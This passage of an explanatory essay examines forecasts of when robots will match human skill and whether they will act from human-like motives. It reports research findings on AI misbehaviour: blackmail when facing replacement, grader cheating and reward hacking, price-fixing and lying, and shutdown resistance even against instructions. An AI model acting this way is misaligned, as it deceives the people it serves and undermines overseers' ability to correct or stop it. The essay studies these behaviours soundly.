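| Lifetime | one brain performs from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient machines | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network needs if each lesson takes up to 17 minutes of experience | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Medium horizon | the same network needs if each lesson takes up to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
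| Long horizon | the same network needs if each lesson takes up to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Genome | a network needs if it runs like a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

A "lesson" here is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

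To convert computing requirements into dates, she projected that training methods would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training runs to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. These projections gave a chance of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

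### What went wrong with the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is a series of imaginary arguments, the first with Moravec, who had predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky objected that a machine needn't use resources the way a brain does. He argued, for example, that nobody would infer that human-level AI should have appeared once computers could draw 20 watts, as a brain does. He also expected researchers to discover better methods than those of 2020, which would make the computing estimates irrelevant and bring human-level AI sooner than Cotra forecast. He offered few dates, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

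*“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a reply on Cold Takes by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, defends using the method's forecast as a rough latest date rather than a best guess. If developers could succeed by a certain year just by training one enormous model, they will probably find a cheaper way before then.

By 2026, Cotra's date looked about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to her estimate of how quickly training methods improve. She had expected about 30% a year, but the real figure was closer to 200%. Her main source had measured how much less computing newer programs needed to match a 2012 image classifier. Researchers later found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as image classification. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent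 less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

Taking better methods and extra chips together, effective computing grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. If a developer has $F_0$ now and needs $F$, and effective computing grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait is

$$t = \frac{\log (F/F_0)}{\log g}$$

The language model GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train in 2020. Reaching the medium-horizon anchor from there would take 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 11 years at 10.7-fold. The faster rate therefore moves the date from 2041 to 2031 with the same brain estimate. Cotra's own median was later because she expected growth to slow and gave weight to much larger anchors. In 2025, John Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of her model and got a forecast of 2030.

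Yudkowsky was right that a comparison with the brain can't establish a date. But the change of method he expected hadn't happened by the time of the retrospective. The brain figures also weren't the main problem with Cotra's forecast, since, as Astral Codex Ten points out, keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely have changed it.

### Enough computing is not a way to learn

By Carlsmith's estimate, a humanoid robot could already carry a computer that matches the brain's computing power. NVIDIA rates its Jetson Thor, a computer for robots released in 2025, at about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, though at very low numerical precision. Installing one doesn't make a robot as skilled as a person. Carlsmith warned that the right software might be very hard to create, and that training a system takes far more computing than running it.

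Cotra bases her anchors on the brain's size and speed, and sometimes on the length of a childhood, and assumes that engineers will train the machine with the methods of 2020. Her anchors therefore don't supply the missing method either. A forecaster can accept all her figures without believing that any finding about dopamine or the cerebellum will ever help a robot.

The gaps between the anchors give a rough idea of how much time such a finding might save. The lifetime anchor needs about three million times less computing than the medium-horizon one. If neuroscientists discovered how people learn so much in one lifetime, and engineers could use the discovery to achieve that full reduction, they would gain about 12 years at 3.6-fold annual growth but only about 6 at 10.7-fold, because faster progress in computing and ordinary methods would make up the same difference sooner.

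This applies less well to robots, because they also lack enough physical experience, which more chips alone don't provide. None of the anchors measures how much of that experience a robot needs. A forecast that computing will be sufficient by 2030 is therefore weak evidence of whether a robot will be able to care for an elderly person by then.

### Dates for robots themselves

Forecasts about robots usually start from a task rather than an amount of computing. Fellous and colleagues gave dates in the roadmap from the NeuroAI workshop, and Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018. The site Metaculus (2024) combines the predictions of volunteer forecasters. On Manifold, people bet play money on the question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?*

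| Who and when | What has to happen | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fellous and colleagues, April 2026 | Robots act autonomously in unstructured human settings, handle novelty, work with people and keep learning | In 10 to 20 years, so 2036 to 2046 |
| Brooks, July 2026 | Dexterous robot hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 |
| Brooks, July 2026 | A robot on sale can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | No earlier than 2030, or 2035 for an affordable one |
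| Brooks, July 2026 | A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028, and probably much later |
| Brooks, July 2026 | A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Someone develops a reliable, general household robot | Median of August 2032 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | A robot that changes diapers is on sale | Median of July 2041 |
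| Manifold, December 2025 | Someone develops a reliable, general household robot before 2030 | 49% |
| A humanoid company's chief executive, as reported by Brooks in January 2026 | Humanoids are in 10% of US households | 2030 (a company target) |

The roadmap's dates are research goals, and the group attaches no probabilities to them. It believes that five-year projections tend to be too optimistic and ten- to twenty-year ones too cautious, and cites the Human Genome Project, which finished ahead of schedule. At least one of the group's own dates looks cautious. It expects fleets of robots that share experience in five to ten years, but Wang and colleagues had already trained a fleet of 16 this way in 2026. The group also expects a coarse simulation of a mouse brain within five years, a primate brain in about ten and a human brain in about twenty. If its dates for robots are right, most of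 the findings that help to build them will have to come from nonhuman animals.

Brooks's "no earlier than" dates are lower limits, so they can be wrong only if something happens earlier. He now thinks his dates for a home robot may be too early, because he had seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could cope with real homes, including their steps. Figure's later tests in unfamiliar homes used a different criterion, performance on three chores. Brooks's doubts about dexterity concern hands and touch data more than gaps in findings about the brain.

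The company's target would put robots in about 13 million homes by 2030. Brooks says no technology has ever spread at anything like that rate. The figure is better read as a sales ambition than as a forecast.

Metaculus and Manifold disagree on what looks like the same question. Metaculus's forecasters gave a likely range of April 2029 to June 2038, which implies a chance before 2030 well below Manifold's 49%. Only 53 people contributed to that estimate, and 18 to the one about diapers. Both estimates are also old for such a fast-moving field. In October 2025, Metaculus (2024) showed a 42% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030, and by July 2026 the chance had risen to 74%. The reasons listed there include both π0.7 and cheap Chinese manufacturing, so part of the rise reflects falling prices rather than better learning.

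Two other questions on the site are not direct forecasts of skill. The median date for Tesla's robots to be available to US consumers was May 2029. A company can sell a robot that does very little, so that date doesn't show when robots will be skilled. A Metaculus question from 2023 on when the public will no longer be able to tell a humanoid robot from a human had a median of August 2056, but a robot could do all the housework long before anyone mistook it for a person.

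Expert surveys of "human-level AI" often leave out robots. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, said 2047. The definition covers only non-physical work. An AI system would have to beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every such occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This strict definition helps explain why the panel's date is later than Metaculus's date for a household robot.

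The same experts may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The best model's limit at that success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours.

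### A forecast with two routes

None of these forecasters gives a separate probability that robots will need new findings about the brain. A simple model with illustrative numbers can show how much that matters.

Choose a standard, such as a reliable household robot, and a year, such as 2040. Let $q$ be the chance that robots can't reach the standard without new brain findings. If they can, suppose the chance of success by 2040 is 0.7. If they can't, neuroscientists must make the right finding and it must transfer, with a chance of 0.4, and engineers must then build it into a working robot in time, with a chance of 0.5. The chance of success on that route is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, and the overall forecast is

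$$P = 0.7\,(1-q) + 0.2\,q = 0.7 - 0.5\,q$$

The forecast is 0.60 at $q = 0.2$, 0.45 at $q = 0.5$, and 0.30 at $q = 0.8$. Two people who disagree only about whether robots need neuroscience can therefore make forecasts that differ by a factor of two.

People with opposite views about transfer can also arrive at nearly the same forecast, so a date alone isn't enough to tell which view a forecaster holds. Suppose a NeuroAI enthusiast sets $q$ at 0.8 but, being confident about the field's progress, replaces 0.4 and 0.5 with 0.8 and 0.7. The route through neuroscience then has a 0.56 chance of success, and the overall forecast is 0.59. Someone who thinks brain findings are probably unnecessary, with $q$ at 0.2 and the original numbers, gets 0.60. This may be why the workshop group can argue that current methods have deep flaws and still expect autonomous robots within twenty years.

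The 0.5 for engineering may be too high. Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. If so, a finding made in 2032 would be unlikely to produce a finished robot by 2040. Lowering the 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the forecast from 0.30 to 0.20 at $q = 0.8$, but only from 0.60 to 0.58 at $q = 0.2$. The wait could be shorter, however, for an idea that engineers can already program, such as prospective configuration.

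### Evidence that should change the forecast

The best evidence for lowering $q$ is the success of ordinary methods at tasks that people thought would need the brain's methods. Helix 2.5, π0.7 and the success of plain replay against forgetting are evidence of this kind. Suppose Figure raised its success rate in unfamiliar homes from 56% to 90% just by adding recordings, and a forecaster thought this three times as likely if brain findings are unnecessary as if they are necessary. A forecaster who started at $q = 0.5$ should then move to 0.25, which raises the forecast from 0.45 to about 0.58.

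If success stopped rising while the data kept doubling, $q$ should go up, but by less than NeuroAI's supporters might like. The robot might need better fingers or touch sensors, which more knowledge of learning wouldn't provide. Engineers might also find a new method without help from neuroscience, as they did with the transformer. A plateau should therefore lower the 0.7 as well as raise $q$. Brooks expects academics to try several replacements for today's artificial neurons over the next decade, with no clear winner by 2036.

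If a brain-derived method, such as a new cerebellar controller, beat the best standard one with equal data and computing, that would be a good reason to raise the 0.4, because it would show that findings can transfer. It should raise $q$ only if the standard methods had stalled on the same task despite serious attempts to improve them. Otherwise, it would show that the finding is useful, but not that robots need it. Settling the dispute over dopamine would also affect the 0.4 much more than $q$.

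Time passing is also evidence. If 2040 arrived and robots still hadn't reached the standard, someone who had started at $q = 0.5$ should update to

$$q' = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

because failure was more likely if robots needed brain findings (0.8) than if they didn't (0.3).

### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is the possibility that AI could speed up the research itself. When Davidson added this to Cotra's model in 2023, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. In the two-route model, faster research would improve the chances on both routes. If it raised the 0.7 to 0.8, the 0.4 to 0.6 and the 0.5 to 0.7, the forecast would rise from 0.60 to 0.72 at $q = 0.2$, and from 0.30 to 0.50 at $q = 0.8$. Disagreement about $q$ would then matter somewhat less, because the route through neuroscience has more room to improve. AI can't speed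 up every step, though, because mice still need days to learn and someone has to test robots on real floors.

In the model, brain findings are also either necessary or irrelevant, though they might only bring the date forward by a few years. Each standard, from stacking shelves to learning a household's habits, needs a separate $q$, so a single date for when robots will "match human skill" makes little sense.

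Finally, after a robot reaches the standard, robots still have to be produced in large numbers and adopted before they are common in people's homes. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume that robots can already do most manual work and ask how quickly factories and parts suppliers could produce them. Brooks says software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and he thinks hardware takes even longer. In 1987 he heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2026 the robot taxi company Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

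## Forecasts of whether robots will act from human-like motives

Knowing exactly when robots will be able to do housework would not be enough to predict what will motivate them. A robot's skill depends mostly on how well it learns and how much experience it gets, while its motives depend more on what its training rewards and whom it imitates. Here a motive means whatever reliably directs a robot's choices, such as a drive to keep its battery charged, whether or not the robot feels anything.

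### Four kinds of household robot

Suppose a toddler trips and starts to cry while a robot is tidying the room. The robot puts down the toys and comforts the child. It could do this for very different reasons, depending on how it learns and what signals trained it.

| Learning method | Training signals | Why it comforts the child | What to expect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Engineers' targets, such as matching demonstrations or finishing chores | People in its training data comfort crying children | Human-like conduct in situations the data covers, and less of it after heavy reinforcement learning |
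| Ordinary | Human-like drives, including one that responds to distress in others | The child's distress counts as a cost to the robot | Help for anyone whose distress it can detect |
| Brain-like | Engineers' targets, such as a quiet house | Comforting happens to be the cheapest way to stop the noise | Skilled pursuit of the target, even when that is bad for the child |
| Brain-like | Human-like drives | Roughly the reason a person would have | The closest match to human motives, possibly including jealousy and resentment |

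Helix 2.5 and π0.7 combine ordinary learning with targets set by engineers, and most household robots sold in the next few years will probably do the same. Nobody has built a capable household robot with a brain-like learning method, so forecasts about such robots rely on arguments and experiments with other systems.

### A capable learner without social drives

Byrnes expects a brain-like learner without human social drives to be dangerous. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies.

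Byrnes asks how a machine could do something as hard as building up a company over several years. Random actions would almost never work, so something has to pick out the rare ones that do. He thinks only two methods can do this well enough. A machine can imitate people who already have the skill, or it can have preferences about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. He calls the second method consequentialism, and thinks reinforcement learning, planning algorithms and the brain all use it.

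Such a search can favor harmful means because it considers any means available. Suppose a robot loses one point for each minute of crying it can hear and one for each minute away from its chores. If it comforts the toddler, which takes five minutes and stops the crying after two, it loses seven points. If it carries the toddler to another room and shuts the door, which takes one minute, it loses two. Byrnes's own example is a machine that wants a person to be happy and considers drugging them by force.

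Byrnes thinks people mostly don't behave like this because the brain's steering subsystem gives them social instincts. Engineers would have to build something similar, and in the talk *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he says researchers will probably create powerful brain-like AI before they know how to do this.

Byrnes's evidence is reward hacking in ordinary reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about household robots than about superintelligence, because Byrnes is writing about machines that could invent new sciences, and a robot that only searches for better ways to fold a towel has few chances to be ruthless. The argument also barely depends on whether the robot learns like a brain, since it applies to any robot that searches hard enough for reward.

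### Human conduct without a human brain

Byrnes doesn't think today's language models are ruthless, because he believes they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* goes further and calls human-like behaviour the default. The company, which makes the AI model Claude, says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

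A longer post of the same name, *The persona selection model*, explains why. A model that learns to predict human text has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would do. Later training then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. If training rewards response $y$ in situation $x$, characters who would respond that way become more likely:

$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{character})\,P(\text{character})$$

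Suppose a robot's model gives 95% of its weight to an honest helper and 5% to a dishonest one. The honest helper would hide a broken mug 2% of the time and the dishonest one 60% of the time. If training rewards the robot once for hiding a mug, the formula raises the dishonest helper's share to about 61%, so the robot may also lie about whether it locked the back door. Real training needs many examples, each with a much smaller effect.

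Language models have generalised in this way. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also began to produce statements about wanting to harm people. This wider effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, so that writing it was no longer a sign of bad character. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by putting the number of US states at 38.

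Models also learn something like emotions from human text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which Claude, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of such tests. Strengthening an internal pattern associated with desperation raised the rate, and strengthening one associated with calm lowered it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

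Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found these patterns by having the model write stories about 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also had the model choose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings. On the usual version of that scale, this would raise the activity's share of wins against an equally rated rival from half to about 77%. Adding the "hostile" pattern lowered scores by 303 points, which would cut the share from half to about 15%.

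This is strong evidence that human-like patterns can direct a system's choices even if it doesn't learn like a brain. It applies best to the speech and planning of robots that run on language models. The persona argument relies partly on assistants being trained mainly on conversation, which the post contrasts with training a model to move robotic arms. Helix 2.5 didn't start from a vision-language model, so there is less reason to expect a human-like character in it than in π0.7.

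### Where imitation wears thin

Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion patterns in Claude's activity but, unlike in humans, no sign of a lasting emotional state. The patterns mostly reflect what matters for the next few words, though the model can still use earlier text. A robot built on such a model might say it was worn out after a long day without having any state that resembles tiredness.

Reinforcement learning can also make a system behave less like a human. For instance, the robot that learned to plug in a cable started from human demonstrations but developed its own technique with practice.

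Training can change more than a model's skills. In a comment on *The persona selection model*, a reader recalls that OpenAI researchers caught a model cheating its grading system during training, partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. The post reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to maximise a simulated company's profits, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations.

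In another test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a person was about to flip a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it avoids. The model predicted the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and the other result 1% of the time. Across many such texts, the version without assistant training usually gave both results about even odds. Assistant training evidently affected the model's predictions of coin flips as well as what the assistant says.

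Such departures can be hard to notice. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the desperation pattern during impossible coding tasks, Claude cheated more often, but its written reasoning sometimes stayed calm and methodical. A parent who expects a robot under pressure to sound flustered could miss that something was wrong.

Byrnes thinks that enough reinforcement learning would eventually erase the human influence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make discoveries as humanity has, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that only consequentialism would work for that long. One commenter objected that people are consequentialists too, but their social instincts keep them from being ruthless, and a model might learn that combination by imitation. Byrnes replied that models are good at imitating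 what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not the learning in between.

The Anthropic researchers are unsure. They expect more reinforcement learning to make room for goals that don't come from any human character, especially in systems that use senses people lack or run machinery in many factories at once. But they hadn't noticed their model getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when such training grew substantially. People also fix prices and cheat, so most of these departures so far look more like a human-like character going wrong than like an alien one.

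### Building in pain and concern

Some researchers would rather give machines drives on purpose. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether simulated agents would share food. One agent could eat or pass food to a partner who had no other way of getting any. Each agent had a drive $D$ that was about 0.05 when it was fed and 3.0 when it was hungry, and learned to keep its drive low. In some versions, the partner's drive also counted:

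$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

An agent that passes food instead of eating has a 10% chance of going hungry, which adds about 0.3 to its expected drive. Feeding a hungry partner lowers the partner's drive by about 2.9. At $w = 0.5$, the setting Yoshida and Man used, the agent counts half of that reduction, or about 1.45, which is well above the 0.3 it risks by sharing. At $w = 0$ it counts none of the reduction, so sharing only raises its own expected drive.

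Agents that could see their partner's hunger but had no stake in it didn't learn to help. Agents with a stake did, and those that could also see the hunger passed food when the partner most needed it. In a larger world, where the agent had to infer its partner's state from outward expressions, the pair survived for about 340 steps on average when the agent had only this information, and about 2,800 when it also had a stake.

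Every agent used the same standard reinforcement learning method, so the experiment is good evidence that concern for others can depend on the training signal and doesn't need a brain-like learner. But the agents' world was very simple, and the researchers put the concern in by hand. The agents also learned to read others' expressions by studying their own, which worked because the others produced expressions in the same way. A robot has no face or body like a toddler's to learn from. If its drive depends on how upset the child looks, distracting an injured child could satisfy that drive as well as treating the injury would.

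Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose something more ambitious. They want machines that can suffer damage, can permanently stop working and have to look after themselves. Such a machine would try to keep its options open, a goal they express as empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much influence a robot's actions $A$ have over its future state $S'$. A robot that can reliably bring about eight different outcomes has three bits of empowerment, and one with a flat battery has none. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a robot would learn to protect people because they can widen or narrow its options. It might even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

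A toddler is not a reliable partner, and neither is someone with advanced dementia. A robot that cares for people because they are useful to it has the least reason to care for those who need it most. Yoshida and Man's results also count against the idea that vulnerability is enough. Their agents could go hungry, and the simulation ended for both if either stayed hungry too long, yet they didn't help without a direct stake in each other's hunger. (The reward included no separate penalty for an early end, so a stronger drive to survive might have changed this.)

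Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be worse. That may be true of a superintelligence, but it's a poor reason to give a household robot a drive that could make it harder to switch off.

*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) makes a more modest proposal. Many robots show a red light when their battery runs low, but few people would say the robots feel bad about it. The paper suggests routing such signals through an artificial insula, named after a brain region involved in pain and other bodily feelings. This hub would link the robot's internal states with events around it and mark them as good or bad. A robot that got stuck under the sofa could then learn to avoid the sofa, which it couldn't learn from a warning light alone.

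Pain signals of this kind could protect a robot's hands without resembling human suffering. Whether they might ever involve suffering is a separate question. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, cited in the survey *Artificial Emotion* (2025), argued for a global moratorium on work that risks creating artificial suffering. Nobody can yet test a robot for feelings, so it makes sense to use the simplest signal that keeps the robot safe.

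### The brain as a model for safe AI

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* argued more broadly for studying the brain, because people are the only known example of general intelligence and usually cope with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean and cooperate. Its 14 authors, including Marblestone, assessed seven ways neuroscience might help make AI safe, from copying the robustness of human vision to simulating whole brains. The proposal most closely related to motives is to work out the brain's reward functions and use the findings to specify better goals for machines.

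Marblestone has since developed that proposal in Asterisk, where he suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to find out which signals make an animal friendly. He also discusses an idea from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who finds the maternal instinct hopeful because it lets a baby control a much more capable adult. Marblestone warns that even a full understanding of human motives might not apply to a superintelligence. He adds that Byrnes's theory will matter little for AI safety if language models turn out to be enough.

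Another of the seven proposals, using neuroscience's methods to look inside AI systems, has already produced more results. Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments resemble recording from neurons and then stimulating them. Such work can reveal a dangerous motive in a machine, whether or not the machine has anything like a human drive.

The obvious objection is that human brains aren't safe, since people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Byrnes points out that the same innate rewards must somehow produce the desire for revenge and the wish to spend time with popular people. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* accepts that an exact copy of the brain would reproduce these faults, and recommends copying only the useful parts.

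Selective copying is sensible, but it may be difficult if one drive has both good and bad effects. A robot with a maternal instinct might look after a toddler but also push away a visiting child who grabbed the toddler's toy. A robot attached to a family could become jealous of the babysitter. Until researchers know which circuits produce which effects, they can't be sure of getting the care without the aggression. Yoshida and Man's coupled drive avoids some of this problem because it copies one simple idea from human empathy.

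### When people are a good guide to robots

People often predict what a robot will do by imagining a person in its place. How well this works depends on whether the robot's behaviour has the same cause as the person's, or a different cause that would produce the same behaviour in the situation being predicted. The table applies this to a robot that runs on a language model trained on human text.

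| Forecast | Are people a good guide? |
|---|---|
| It will speak kindly to a crying child in an ordinary living room | Yes. Its training data contains many similar scenes. |
| It will cut corners more often after repeated failures | Probably. Experiments have found a cause inside one language model, though in coding tasks and not housework. |
| It will grow tired of tidying after several months | No. There is no evidence of a lasting state that could build up. |
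| It will resist shutdown because it wants to live | Not on present evidence. Resistance can have other causes. |

Comparing robots to people can be misleading when a robot resists shutdown. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a robot dog, controlled by a language model, that sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown. In a person, that would look like a wish to survive, but researchers at Google DeepMind attributed similar behaviour in earlier tests to ambiguous instructions, according to BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*.

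Ambiguous instructions can't easily explain all shutdown resistance. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to. The models differed greatly, though, and their behaviour changed with the instruction's wording and position. The paper's title points to unfinished tasks as a trigger. If finishing the task is what matters, a robot might resist shutdown halfway through washing the dishes but accept it afterwards, whereas a robot that feared death should resist both times.

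More observations in familiar settings won't reveal a robot's motives, because every plausible motive would produce the same behaviour there. A robot could comfort a thousand crying toddlers because it imitates parents, because their distress reduces its own reward, or because it is penalised for noise. Passing the NeuroAI Turing test wouldn't reveal its motives either, since brain-like internal activity in the tested situations doesn't guarantee human-like motives in other situations.

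Engineers can learn more about a robot's motives by separating cues that usually occur together. They could play a recording of crying in an empty room while an actor sits nearby, silent and apparently hurt. If the robot switches off the loudspeaker and goes back to tidying, its owners shouldn't expect it to help their child when the child is hurt but quiet, as a kind babysitter would.
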